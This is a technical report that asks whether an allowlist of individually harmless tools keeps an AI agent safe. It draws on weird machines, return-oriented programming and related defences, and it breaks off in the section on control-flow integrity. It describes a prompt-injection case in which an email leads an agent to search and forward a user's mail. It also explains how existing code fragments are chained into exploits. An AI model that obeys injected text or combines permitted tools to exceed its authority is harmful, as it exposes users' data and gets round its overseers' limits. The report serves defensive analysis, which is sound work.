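# Weird Machines and Return-Oriented Programming as Precedents for AI Agents with Limited Tools

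## What an allowlist of harmless tools promises

A weird machine is an unintended computer inside a system, programmed through the system's inputs. Attackers and researchers have built weird machines from parts that look too limited to compute anything, including the commands of an image format, the entries in a configuration file and, in return-oriented programming, short fragments of a program's own code. In each case, the system already contained or accepted every operation the builder used, and the builder chose only the order and the data.

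An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a file or sends a message. To keep an agent safe, its developer can write an allowlist, a list of the only tools the agent may call, and leave out every tool that could do damage. Whether this works depends on what the allowed tools can do together. The older security cases show what can happen when people combine parts that were each judged safe on their own.

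### How an agent uses its tools

The model in an agent produces only text. Ordinary software around it supplies a task and a description of each available tool. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives its inputs, and the software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it chooses again. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same loop, in which an agent calls a model repeatedly and uses earlier outputs to direct later calls. It is an entry in a list of risks for applications of large language models (LLMs) maintained by the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Because the agent can affect files, accounts and people only through tools, the software can block any call that is not on the allowlist, whatever the model has written.

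Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The agent's software passes requests to the server and returns the answers. One agent may have tools from several suppliers, none of whom has seen the others' tools.

Each tool call is a primitive, a single operation that a restricted system permits. Composition means using several primitives in sequence so that the output or effect of one feeds the next. An agent that reads a file and then copies a sentence from it into a message has composed two primitives. Composition is the reason for having an agent, but the model picks the sequence while it works. Aikido, a security vendor, counts this run-time assembly of tools among the properties that set agents apart from earlier software. A developer can therefore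 review the list of tools in advance, but not every sequence it permits.

An outsider may also influence the sequence. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text, such as a line in an incoming email, and wrongly treats it as an instruction, for example to forward the rest of the mailbox. A database can distinguish commands from values because it receives them separately. A language model has no such separation because the developer's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive in one stream, as Respan (2026), a vendor of tools for testing agents, explains in its guide to the OWASP list. Filters and training make injections succeed less often, but no known method stops them all.

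### The claim and its ancestry

This report tests the claim that an agent can do no harm with its tools if every tool on its allowlist is harmless. The claim is attractive because it does not depend on the model's good sense. It should hold even if the model is confused or an attacker has taken control of it through an injection, because the worst the agent can do is call harmless tools.

That reasoning has half a century of security practice behind it. Its usual starting point is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that set out eight principles for designing protection into computers. The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is the case for allowlists in particular, because it holds that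 a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. Mistakes in a list of permissions tend to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while mistakes in a list of prohibitions tend to let something through, which nobody may notice in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected more modest benefits from least privilege than the claim about agents promises. They wrote that it mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs, which makes unwanted uses less likely. They described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and they knew that a list of direct permissions can mislead. In their example, finding out whether a user, O'Hara, has any way to reach a certain file means checking whether he is on the list of people who may open it, whether he may change that list, and whether he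 may change the list of people who may change it. Permission to edit a list reveals nothing in the file, but O'Hara could use it to add his own name and then read the file.

Current guidance for agents applies least privilege one tool at a time. Google's advice to app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, extends the principle to every tool and function that the model can reach or trigger. The fullest treatment is the 2025 entry from OWASP, which traces damaging actions to three root causes:

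- Excessive functionality: a developer wants an agent to read documents, but the chosen tool can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool for reading a database connects through an account that may also insert, update and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Developers should therefore remove tools that the task does not require, strip unneeded functions from the rest, and prefer narrow tools to open-ended ones. OWASP's example of an open-ended tool is one that runs shell commands, typed instructions that let a user operate a whole computer. If an agent only needs to write its output to a file, a shell tool can do that, but it will also run any other command the model produces. A tool that only writes files cannot run those other commands.

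In another of OWASP's scenarios, a personal assistant summarises incoming mail using a tool that can also send mail. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. A read-only mail tool, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft would have prevented the forwarding. The scenario is a fair argument for the allowlist, because with a read-only tool the model would still obey the injection but the agent would have no means of sending anything.

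OWASP's current edition, dated 3 August 2026, moves excessive agency from sixth place to third. The ranking drew on incident records for the first time, as well as a vote. The project collected 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave them a quarter of the weight. The advice hardly changed. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's comparison of the two editions, reports the same three root causes and the same preference for narrow tools over shells, arbitrary code and unrestricted web requests. The incident record supports the view that agents with too much reach cause damage, but the claim depends on how often agents with a well-trimmed tool list still cause damage, which the record does not measure.

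OWASP does not assert the claim, which is better understood as an inference that a developer may draw after following all of the tool-by-tool advice. OWASP's remedies include human approval for high-impact actions and checks in the systems that receive an agent's requests. According to Aviatrix, a network security vendor, the tool misuse entry in OWASP's separate list for agentic applications also covers cases where several tools are chained to produce an outcome that no single tool was authorised to produce.

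Practitioners disagree about how far to take that inference. In reactions to the 2026 list collected by the software security company ReversingLabs, Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth argued that nobody can guarantee a model will not be fooled, but that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. If a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the attacker gains little. Larry Maccherone, founder of the firm Lumenize, objected that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, and nobody can approve behaviour before it exists. He would focus on detecting failures fast and letting the system adapt. Both points can be true, because Hayes is describing what an agent can reach and Maccherone is describing what it does within that limit. A developer can fix the limit beforehand, but an allowlist constrains the agent's behaviour within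 it only as far as the permitted tools do.

### When the inference is valid

There is a version of the claim that one can prove. Call a state of the world acceptable if it contains no harm of the kind that concerns us, such as a lost file or a secret in the wrong hands, and let *A* be the set of acceptable states. The state includes what the agent and everyone else have learned so far. Write *t*(*s*, *x*) for the state that results when tool *t* runs on input *x* in state *s*. Now suppose that every tool on the list meets this condition:

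if *s* is in *A*, then *t*(*s*, *x*) is in *A*, for every input *x*.

An agent that starts in an acceptable state is still in one after its first call. The second call therefore also starts and ends in *A*, and so does every later call. As long as only the tools change the state, no sequence of calls leads out of *A*, however clever the agent or its attacker is.

The condition is much stricter than what people usually mean by a harmless tool. It covers every acceptable state, including odd ones left by earlier calls, whereas a reviewer is likely to picture a single call in an ordinary state. For example, a page of text that the narrow file-writing tool saves in a folder of reports is inert, but the computer will run the same text as a program if the tool saves it in a folder whose contents run at start-up. Whether the tool is harmless depends on where it may write and what other software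 does with the file, and neither fact appears in the tool's name or description.

Information can leak in a similar way. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system that releases certain statistics from a salary file but no individual entries, and they note that someone might still work out protected information from the permitted answers. Suppose an office has five employees and a tool reports the average salary of any group of four or more. The average for all five is $12,000, so they earn $60,000 in total. The average for the four longest-serving is $11,000, so those four earn $44,000 in total and the newest employee earns $16,000. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, so the tool looks harmless one call at a time. It fails the stricter condition because someone who already has the first answer can use the second to work out a salary.

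The case for an allowlist rests on the claim that an agent limited to harmless tools can do no harm. This can be proved if "harmless" means harmless in every state the agent can bring about, but it is hard to show that real tools meet that standard. If "harmless" means only that each tool looks safe when examined on its own, the claim is a prediction about how the tools combine, and it may be wrong. Developers who rely on an allowlist are mostly relying on that prediction.

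### Computing anything with three instructions

Many results about weird machines end with a proof that some simple format is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, given enough time and memory. A format needs surprisingly few features to be Turing-complete.

Consider a machine with a few counters, each holding a whole number from zero upwards. It has three instructions: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, and jump to another line of the program if a counter is zero. There is no instruction for adding two numbers. To add 2 and 3, put 2 in counter A, 3 in counter B and 0 in a spare counter C, and run this program:

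1. If B is zero, jump to line 5.
2. Subtract one from B.
3. Add one to A.
4. If C is zero, jump to line 1.
5. End.

Nothing ever changes C, so line 4 always sends the machine back to the top. Each round moves one unit from B to A.

| Point in the run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 |
| After the first round | 3 | 2 |
| After the second round | 4 | 1 |
| After the third round | 5 | 0 |

On the fourth visit to line 1, B is zero, so the machine jumps to the end with the answer, 5, in A. The program adds by combining primitives, none of which is addition. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a longer program of the same kind can multiply. Computers store text and pictures as numbers, so further programs can process those too. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that two counters are enough for any computation if they can grow without limit and the input is suitably encoded, though such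 a machine would be extremely slow.

Most of what the machine can compute depends on the conditional jump, which lets it repeat a step as often as the data require and choose between steps according to what it has computed so far. Without the jump, a program of five lines carries out five operations and stops. A reviewer who wants to know whether a restricted format might work as a computer can therefore look for a way to change a stored value and a way for that value to determine what happens next.

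### Computation and authority

The counter machine can carry out any computation, but it cannot affect anyone by itself. Given enough time, it could find the best move in a chess position or try every key to a cipher, but it has no file, network connection or screen, so its answers stay in a counter until somebody reads them. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, it could run in complete isolation, in a compartment that neither information nor control can enter or leave.

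A program might only be able to send a single email with the fixed text "Payment approved" to a company's finance department. It cannot add 2 and 3, but if the department acts on such messages, one run of the program can move a large sum of money. The program has almost no ability to compute, but it has authority, meaning the effects on data, systems or people that a program or agent can cause.

The ability to compute and the authority to act are separate gains, and proving one does not prove the other. A Turing-complete file format may give its user no new authority, while a list of tools that cannot express even a loop may carry enough authority to ruin a business. The two do interact, however. If the email program could choose its own text, the ability to compute would be very useful, because the program could put stolen data or a targeted lie into the message. With the text fixed, computation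 affects only whether and when the message is sent.

How a security case bears on the claim about agents therefore depends on three things: which primitives the system permitted, what someone built from them, and what new effect on the world followed that the builder could not have caused before. An account of the primitives should also name any fault in the system that the attacker needed, since an attack that depends on a programming error is weaker evidence against a list of correctly working tools. What someone built may be a full computer, or something as small as the subtraction that exposed a salary. In the salary example, the system permitted averages over groups, and the asker calculated the difference between two totals and learned one person's pay, which the system had never authorised the asker to see.

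## Return-oriented programming: arbitrary programs from existing code

In return-oriented programming, an attacker makes a running program carry out a new computation using only machine code that the program already contains. Attackers developed the method because operating systems had begun to block data from running as code. This protection worked like an allowlist, in that only what the program had loaded as code could run.

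### The stack and the return address

A program consists of functions, blocks of code that can call one another. On the x86, the processor family in most desktop computers, a call instruction places a return address on the stack, an area of memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. The return address is the location of the instruction to run once the called function has finished. The processor has registers, small storage slots for the values it is working on. One of them, the stack pointer, holds the location of the top item on the stack.

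The called function ends with a return instruction, `ret`. *Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, describes its two effects. The processor reads the word (four bytes, on the machines discussed here) at the stack pointer and continues running from the address stored in it, and the stack pointer moves to the next word. The instruction does not check that the address is the one the call put there.

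The stack also holds a function's working data, including buffers, which are fixed-size blocks of memory for input such as a name or a line of text. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, attacked a small test program that has a 64-byte buffer, followed by four bytes of bookkeeping and then the return address. The program copies its input into the buffer without checking the length, so everything after the 68th byte of a long input overwrites the return address and the words beyond it. This is a buffer overflow. When the function returns, the processor continues from whatever address the input supplied.

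An overflow lets the attacker choose where the program goes next, but the attacker also needs useful code there. Traditionally, attackers put machine code in the input itself and pointed the new return address at it.

### W⊕X and return-into-libc

W⊕X (read "W xor X") is the rule that no part of memory may be both writable and executable. A program has to store its input in writable memory, so under W⊕X the processor will not run that input as code. The PaX project brought the rule to Linux, and OpenBSD and Windows adopted versions of it. Intel and AMD added a processor setting that lets an operating system forbid execution in any given page of memory.

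Attackers responded by pointing the return address at executable code already in memory. The best source was libc, the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads and which has functions for handling files, memory and other programs. An attacker can make the program call one of these functions by overwriting the return address with the function's address and placing its inputs in the words that follow. Adding more words lets the attacker run several functions in sequence. A programmer known as Solar Designer suggested this attack, called return-into-libc, in 1997. He also wrote one of the earliest patches to stop code on the stack from running.

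According to Shacham, W⊕X still seemed worth deploying because return-into-libc seemed weaker than injecting code, for two reasons. First, an attacker could call functions one after another but could not branch on a result. Second, the attacker could use only the functions in the program and its libraries, so the maintainers of libc could remove the dangerous ones. One candidate was `system`, which runs a shell command. Attackers used it often, and the background programs on Unix servers rarely needed it. A developer who trims an agent's tool list likewise assumes that the agent can do only what the remaining tools do.

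Shacham removed both limits by reusing fragments of functions, each two or three instructions long and ending in `ret`, instead of whole functions. Removing `system` from the library still leaves the fragments in thousands of other functions, and fragments small enough to do arithmetic can also be arranged to perform conditional branches.

### Instructions that nobody wrote

Many of the fragments appear only when the processor starts decoding partway through one of the program's intended instructions. An x86 instruction can be one byte long or more than ten, and no marker separates one from the next, so starting one byte later may produce a different series of instructions from the same bytes. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "head" inside "the address".

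His example comes from `ecb_crypt`, a function in the version of libc he studied. Ten consecutive bytes of the function, shown below in hexadecimal (base 16, two characters per byte), encode two instructions.

| Where decoding starts | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First byte | f7 c7 07 00 00 00 | `test` | Checks whether any of the lowest three bits of register edi is 1 |
| | 0f 95 45 c3 | `setnz` | Records the answer in memory, 61 bytes below the address in register ebp |
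| Second byte | c7 07 00 00 00 0f | `mov` | Writes a constant to memory at the address in edi |
| | 95 | `xchg` | Swaps registers ebp and eax |
| | 45 | `inc` | Adds one to ebp |
| | c3 | `ret` | Returns |

The byte 0f begins the second intended instruction, but in the shifted reading it is the end of a number. The compiler (the software that turned the source code into machine code) used the last byte, c3, to represent the number −61, but c3 is also the x86 code for `ret`. The instructions in the shifted reading therefore write to memory, change two registers and return, although no programmer or compiler put them there. Because they end in a return, an attacker who controls the stack also controls what runs next.

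Such accidents are common because x86 encoding is dense, so a random string of bytes will probably decode as valid instructions. A reviewer would not see these accidental instructions in the library's source code, or even in the compiler's list of instructions. The library's list of functions therefore understates what its bytes can do.

### The Galileo search

Shacham wrote a program, Galileo, to collect the fragments. It scans the library for the return byte, c3, and works backwards from each one. It checks whether the single byte before the return decodes as an instruction, then whether the two bytes before it do, and so on up to 20 bytes, the longest instruction possible. Each sequence that does forms a fragment of one instruction and a return. Galileo then repeats the checks from the start of that fragment to find longer ones. Working backwards is simpler than decoding forwards from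 every position to look for a return.

Galileo stores its results in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same ending share a branch. The return is the root, and each node further out adds one earlier instruction. Repeated fragments take up a single branch, because an attacker needs only one copy. It built a trie of 15,121 nodes from the library's 1,189,501 executable bytes in 1.6 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor of the time.

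Shacham found 5,483 c3 bytes, or one in 178, in the 975,626 of the library's 1,189,501 bytes that belong to functions listed by name. If those bytes were uniformly random, one in 256 would be c3, for a total of about 3,800. The excess comes from ordinary returns, since 3,429 of the 5,483 are real `ret` instructions that the compiler placed at the ends of functions. The other 2,054 are accidental, which is fewer than random bytes would produce, and 1,692 of them come from one kind of instruction that adds a constant to the register ebx.

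Shacham also designed Galileo to stop when it meets the standard instructions that the compiler put at the end of most functions, because he wanted to show that his method did not depend on them. He used intended returns, but nearly all of his fragments begin in the middle of an intended instruction. A real attacker would have no reason to limit the search this way.

### Gadgets that load and add

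In general, a gadget is an existing piece of a system that someone reuses as a building block for a purpose its designers did not intend. In return-oriented programming, it is a code fragment, or a few run in sequence, that does one small job such as an addition. Shacham also counts the words on the stack that make the fragments run as part of the gadget.

The simplest gadget loads a constant into a register, using the fragment `pop edx; ret`. The `pop` instruction copies the top word of the stack into the register edx and moves the stack pointer on by one word. To load the number 5, the attacker places two words on the stack, first the address of the fragment and then the number.

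| Instruction | What it does | Stack pointer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `ret` from whatever ran before | Reads word 1 and jumps to the fragment | At word 2 |
| `pop edx` | Copies word 2, the number 5, into edx | At word 3 |
| `ret` | Reads word 3 and jumps to the next gadget | At word 4 |

In an ordinary program, a register called the instruction pointer tracks which instruction comes next. In return-oriented programming, the stack pointer does this, and the words on the stack are the program. Some words select operations and others supply data. The processor behaves exactly as its manual specifies, yet the attacker is programming a weird machine in the sense of the previous section, a second computer with its own instruction set. The attacker's program arrives as input that the original program handles as text.

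Addition takes more work, because the library has no fragment that only adds. The most convenient one Shacham found is `add eax, [edx]; push edi; ret` (in Intel notation, where square brackets mean the value stored at an address). It adds a number from memory to the register eax. Then `push`, the opposite of `pop`, puts the contents of edi on the stack, and `ret` takes that word as the next address. The attacker therefore uses an earlier fragment to fill edi with the address of a bare `ret`, which only moves on to the next word.

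Suppose eax already holds 2 and the number 3 is somewhere in memory. The gadget then looks like this:

| Stack word | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address of `pop edi; ret` | Loads word 2 into edi |
| 2 | Address of a bare `ret` | Makes the unwanted `push` harmless |
| 3 | Address of `pop edx; ret` | Loads word 4 into edx |
| 4 | Memory location of the number 3 | Tells the add fragment where to look |
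| 5 | Address of the add fragment | Changes eax from 2 to 5 |
| 6 | Address of the next gadget | Continues the program |

When the add fragment starts, the stack pointer is at word 6. The `push` moves it back to word 5 and writes the address of the bare `ret` there. The processor jumps to that `ret`, which reads word 6, and the program continues. The sum is correct, but word 5 no longer contains the address of the add fragment, so the gadget would fail if a loop ran it again. Shacham made the gadget usable in loops by adding fragments that write the correct address into word 5 before every run.

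Other operations needed similar workarounds. He found no convenient fragment that could apply exclusive or, a standard bit-by-bit operation, to a whole word. He did find one that handled a single byte and then corrupted the register it had used. His gadget runs that fragment four times, rotating the word by one byte between runs. There was also no convenient fragment for multiplication, so a return-oriented program would have to multiply using additions and logical operations. The side effects made the work laborious but didn't prevent any of the operations he needed.

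### A jump that depends on data

The conditional jump was the hardest gadget to build. The x86's conditional jump instructions all change the instruction pointer, but in a return-oriented program the stack pointer determines which code runs next. Shacham needed to move the stack pointer by a chosen distance only if some condition was true. He did this in three phases.

1. Test the value. The instruction `neg eax` replaces eax with its negative. As a side effect it sets the carry flag, a single bit in the processor, to 0 if eax was zero and to 1 if it was anything else.
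2. Copy the flag into memory. The instruction `adc` adds two numbers plus the carry flag, and programmers normally use it for numbers too long to fit in one word. With zero for both numbers, the sum is simply the flag, and another fragment writes this 0 or 1 to memory.
3. Turn the flag into a distance. Negating 1 gives a word in which every bit is 1, while negating 0 leaves every bit 0. A bitwise AND, which keeps a bit only where both words have a 1, then combines this word with the desired jump distance. The result is the full distance or zero, and a last fragment adds it to the stack pointer.

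If *c* is the copied flag and *d* the distance, the stack pointer moves by (−*c*) AND *d*. For a jump of 12 bytes, or three words, the two cases run as follows, showing only the last eight bits of each word:

| | eax was 0 | eax was 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag *c* | 0 | 1 |
| −*c* | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| 12 in binary | 00001100 | 00001100 |
| After the AND | 00000000 | 00001100 |
| Movement of the stack pointer | None | 12 bytes |

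In the left-hand case the next gadget runs, and in the right-hand case the program skips three words. A negative distance sends it back to an earlier gadget, creating a loop. None of the instructions involved is a jump. A reviewer who removed the jump instructions to prevent branching would have left `neg`, `adc` and the bitwise AND in place, because they are plain arithmetic.

This gadget makes the set Turing-complete. Shacham says this is clear by inspection, and we can check it by building the counter machine from the previous section. Its counters can be words in memory. To increment a counter, the program loads the word, adds 1 and stores the result. To decrement it, the program adds −1 instead. The conditional jump provides the third instruction, which jumps when a counter is zero. Real computers have finite memory, so the set is Turing-complete in the same sense as ordinary x86 programs.

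### From computation to effects

A Turing-complete set of gadgets can only change the memory of the program under attack. To affect anything else, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel controls files, networks and other programs. Many functions in libc are wrappers that put a request number and its inputs into registers, call the kernel and return. Shacham fills the registers with his own gadgets, then jumps into the middle of a wrapper, just before the point where it calls the kernel. This lets him make any system call with any inputs, including calls that the original program never makes. He demonstrated this by using one call to start a shell from inside his test program.

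The kernel grants these requests because they come from a program with the right to make them. The attacker therefore gains whatever authority the program had. If the program can read the company's payroll, so can the attacker, but if it runs under an account with few rights, the attacker needs another flaw to gain more.

That authority did not depend on Turing-completeness. In 1999 McDonald showed that a short return-into-libc attack could make a system call that marks a region of memory executable, after which injected code runs as before. Roemer and colleagues, who include Shacham, call Turing-completeness without injected code "irrelevant as a practical matter" on ordinary systems, where a program may change its own memory protections. They credit practical attacks on those systems to Solar Designer, McDonald and others who reused code before 2007. Turing-completeness matters where the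 protections cannot be switched off, and also as an argument against trusting W⊕X. For the claim about agents, the older and simpler attack may be the more telling precedent, because calling a few permitted functions in a fixed order was enough to undo the restriction.

### What the attacker needs first

Return-oriented programming exploits a fault in how a program manages memory, so it doesn't work against a program that handles its input correctly. An attacker must have three things before using it.

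The attacker first needs a fault that lets them redirect the program. The classic case is a buffer overflow on the stack, but errors elsewhere in memory or in the handling of numbers and text formats can also work. The attacker must also control the words that the stack pointer will pass over. An overflow provides both, since the excess input lands on the stack. Roemer and colleagues note that the words can also sit in another part of memory if the attacker can find a fragment that points the stack pointer at them.

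The attacker must also know where the fragments are, because each step of the program is a fragment's address. Most operating systems now load libraries at a random location each time, a defence called address-space layout randomisation. In the versions that Roemer and colleagues describe, the whole library moves as one block, so the distances within it stay the same. If a second fault reveals the location of one function, the attacker can calculate where the fragments are, but otherwise has to guess.

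Return-oriented programming needs a fault, which limits what we can infer from it about a list of tools that work correctly. But the fault only lets the attacker choose the order of operations and the data, and every instruction after that does what its designers specified. An AI agent's model can choose the order and the data from the start.

### The same result on a stricter processor

Shacham argued that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough fragments to perform arbitrary computation. His evidence was one version of one library and a preliminary look at Microsoft's equivalent. Much of his method also relied on starting execution in the middle of instructions, so a sceptic could have attributed the result to a quirk of the x86.

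*When Good Instructions Go Bad* (Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, 2008) tested this on the SPARC, a processor that lacks the quirk. Every SPARC instruction in the test system is four bytes long, and the processor can start reading only at a four-byte boundary, so there are no hidden instructions. The researchers could use only the actual endings of functions, and the standard library of the Solaris operating system, about 1.3 megabytes in size, had more than 4,000 of them.

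These were enough for another Turing-complete set, although the gadgets had to work differently. On the SPARC, returning from a function also switches to a different group of registers, so a value left in a register is hard to find again. The researchers therefore kept their values in memory and used registers only within a gadget. For conditional jumps, they found fragments in which an ordinary branch instruction selects one of two values, and they made those values two possible positions for the stack pointer.

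They also wrote a compiler that translates a small C-like language into gadgets. One test program counted down from ten and then opened a shell. Roemer and colleagues report that the first version took over 12 hours to build by hand, while the compiler reduced the job to about 15 minutes, including testing. A longer program sorted ten random numbers using 152 gadgets and 381 instruction sequences. Automating the work removed the protection that the labour of chaining awkward parts had seemed to offer.

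The SPARC result shows that the attack does not depend on hidden instructions. They make the attacker's job easier on the x86, but a large library of properly written functions has enough useful endings without them. *Return-oriented Programming* (Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, 2008), the slides for a conference talk, extends the thesis to any sufficiently large program without control-flow integrity, a defence that restricts where a program may jump. Other researchers soon built return-oriented programs for several more processor families, including the ARM chips in most phones. The thesis is still a generalisation from examples, and "sufficiently large" has no exact definition.

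### A voting machine that would not run new code

The Sequoia AVC Advantage, an electronic voting machine designed in the early 1980s, enforced a stronger form of W⊕X than desktop computers do. Its software was in read-only memory, and its hardware would not execute instructions from writable memory. On a desktop, a short return-oriented program can make a system call that lifts the W⊕X restriction and then run injected code, so the attacker doesn't need a Turing-complete set of gadgets. No system call could lift the restriction on the AVC Advantage, so the whole attack had to be return-oriented.

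In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues (2009) nevertheless made the machine misbehave in arbitrary ways. They did not have its source code, as Dark Reading reported in *E-Voting Takes Another Hit*, so they first had to work out how the hardware and software functioned. They then exploited a buffer overflow, using a memory cartridge with specially formatted contents to deliver a return-oriented program made of the machine's own code. They say the attack can change the outcome of an election.

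In this case the attacker gained both computation and authority. The attacker could compute anything despite a hardware ban on new code, and because the machine was trusted to count votes, that computation could alter a public result. The demonstration required someone to insert a doctored cartridge, and it left no permanent change. In Science Codex's *Computer scientists*, Checkoway explains that switching the machine off and restarting it from read-only memory removes the attack. The same article describes how the attack could avoid removal by faking the shutdown and later faking a startup when poll workers arrive in the morning.

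The machine's designers could not have checked for this attack, because nobody had invented return-oriented programming when they chose their protections. They judged the attacks of their time soundly, but the machine remained in use for decades while people discovered new ones.

### Automatic chain building in 2026

Shacham picked his fragments from Galileo's output by hand. Researchers have since tried to automate the whole task with software that takes a program and a goal and works out the chain of fragments. Defenders now need this automation too, because they use working chains to decide which faults to repair first. Zeng, Schloegel and colleagues (2026) note in *ropbot* that 52 of the 70 exploits accepted by a Google reward scheme for Linux kernel attacks reuse existing code in this way.

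Most earlier tools guess a list of fragments and then run a slow logical check on whether the fragments fit together and perform the intended task. *Synthesis of Code-Reuse Attacks from p-code Programs* (DenHoed and Melham, 2025) presents one such tool, Crackers. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of fragments, so these tools struggle with large programs, which contain the most fragments.

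Zeng and colleagues' tool, ropbot, first turns the fragments into blocks that can always be chained together. Each block takes its next address from the stack, moves the stack pointer forward and contains no branch whose outcome is undetermined. If a fragment fails one of these conditions, ropbot tries to fix it by adding other blocks. For example, if a fragment works only when a register holds 1, ropbot puts a block before it that loads 1 into that register.

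Setting several registers then becomes a search for the shortest path between states. With three registers there are eight states, one for each combination of registers under control, and each block leads from some states to others. For example, a block that sets the third register but loses control of the first leads from "first only" to "third only". The tool searches for the shortest path to full control, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

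In one test, ropbot built a chain of three calls that attackers commonly use against servers, and it succeeded on all 37 programs. The paper's abstract gives an average time of 2.5 seconds, but its detailed results give 3.7 seconds for this task and 2.5 for a shorter one with a single call. Neither figure includes preparation, which took another 82 seconds per program to find the fragments and 13 to build the blocks, so the whole process took about a minute and a half per program. The perfect score is partly due to selection, since the test included only programs that already contained the functions and instructions the chain would need. In the hardest test, which required one function call with six chosen inputs, ropbot succeeded on only 21 of 64 programs, while the next-best tool succeeded on 4.

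In a broader test, where the goal was a single function call with three chosen inputs, ropbot succeeded on 635 of 1,022 programs and Crackers on 353. Crackers was tested under stricter conditions than its developers had set, because Zeng and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only the stack. They also assumed that the attacker already knows the addresses and can redirect the program, so although automation has made the chaining easy, the attacker still has to find the fault that allows the redirection.

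The broader test also shows that a list of available fragments can be misleading. Setting the third input requires control of a particular register, and only about a third of the programs had a fragment that loads it directly from the stack. The tool still succeeded on 62 percent, because it could often load the value somewhere else and move it, or repair a fragment that looked unusable. When the researchers restricted ropbot to simple fragments that needed no repair, its successes fell from 635 to 319. An inspection that counted only those simple fragments would have missed about half of the programs that the full tool could exploit. The 387 failures don't prove that those programs were safe either, since Zeng and colleagues say that some would be exploitable with a type of fragment that ropbot does not yet use.

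## Defences that remove code fragments or restrict how they join

A return-oriented program needs code fragments, their addresses, and a way to get from each fragment to the next. Defenders have tried to remove these by deleting code that contains fragments, loading code at random addresses, or limiting where a program may jump. These measures leave the underlying memory fault in place and are meant to contain an attacker who has already exploited it.

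### Deleting unused code

Most programs contain code that their users never run. The file-transfer program cURL, for instance, supports 23 protocols, and hardly anyone needs them all. Debloating tools remove unused code automatically, and their developers often cite fewer gadgets as evidence of better security. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, tested that inference with two such tools. CARVE trimmed four software packages at three levels of severity, and CHISEL trimmed nine packages once each, making 21 trimmed versions.

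The number of gadgets fell in all 21, by between 2 and 84 percent. But many of the remaining gadgets had not existed before. In the results table, new gadgets make up between 33 and 72 percent of those left, and more than half in 10 of the 21 versions. (The paper's text gives a minimum of 35 percent and a count of 12, which do not match the table.)

The new gadgets appear because the compiler produces different instructions when the surrounding source code changes. Brown and Pande deleted eight lines from one function in libcurl, cURL's library. Three blocks of instructions merged into one, so the compiler could reorder more instructions. This removed one gadget made from intended instructions and added two new ones. The bytes also changed, which changed the accidental instructions that begin partway through an intended one.

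Brown and Pande checked whether the new gadgets were useful by sorting an attacker's operations into classes, such as adding, loading a register and branching, and counting how many classes each program's gadgets covered. They used three lists of classes, one for each of three levels of attack. Coverage fell on at least one list for all nine of CHISEL's small programs. Among CARVE's 12 versions, coverage rose on at least one list in four and stayed the same on all three lists in two, although all six had fewer gadgets than before.

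Removing more code did not reliably give better results either. The original libcurl had four gadgets for making a system call, which a chain needs in order to affect anything outside the program. The lightly trimmed version had five, the moderately trimmed version had none and the heavily trimmed version had four. None of the gadgets in the trimmed versions were in the original. Brown and Pande then improved the lightly trimmed version by restoring two of the protocols they had removed.

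One consistent benefit of debloating was that chains written for the original program would fail, because in 19 of the 21 versions no gadget survived unchanged at its old position. The attacker would have to build a new chain, although tools like ropbot have since made that much easier. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) accepts Brown and Pande's criticism and treats gadget counts as an unsuitable measure of security.

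Removing a tool from an agent's list does not rewrite the other tools, so the finding about new gadgets does not apply directly. The finding about counts is still relevant to agents, because the number of tools removed is a poor measure of what an attacker can do with the rest.

### Randomised addresses

Address-space layout randomisation changes the fragments' addresses each time the program starts, but one leaked address can undo it when a library moves as a single block. Suppose that in every copy of a library the function `printf` starts 50,000 bytes from the beginning and a useful fragment starts at 72,000. The attacker can learn both distances from their own copy. If the running program leaks that `printf` is at address 9,050,000, the library must begin at 9,000,000 and the fragment must be at 9,072,000. The attacker can locate every other fragment in the library the same way. A bug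 that prints too much of the stack can leak a suitable address, because the stack contains return addresses.

Some researchers therefore randomised the order of functions or even individual instructions, so that one address reveals little about the others. Attackers responded by using faults that let them read memory repeatedly, so they could search the program's code for fragments as it ran. Making code unreadable prevents this direct search, but ordinary data also contains addresses of code, and an attacker who collects those can still work out part of the layout that randomisation is meant to keep secret.

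### Control-flow integrity and the shadow stack

Control-flow integrity (CFI), which Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), restricts how code fragments can join. An analysis of the program first produces a graph showing which functions each call may reach and where each return may go. As the program runs, it checks every indirect transfer (a call, jump or return whose destination it looks up at run time) and stops if the graph does not permit the destination.

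The original design also included a shadow stack, a copy of the return addresses kept in memory the attacker cannot reach. Each return address must match its copy.

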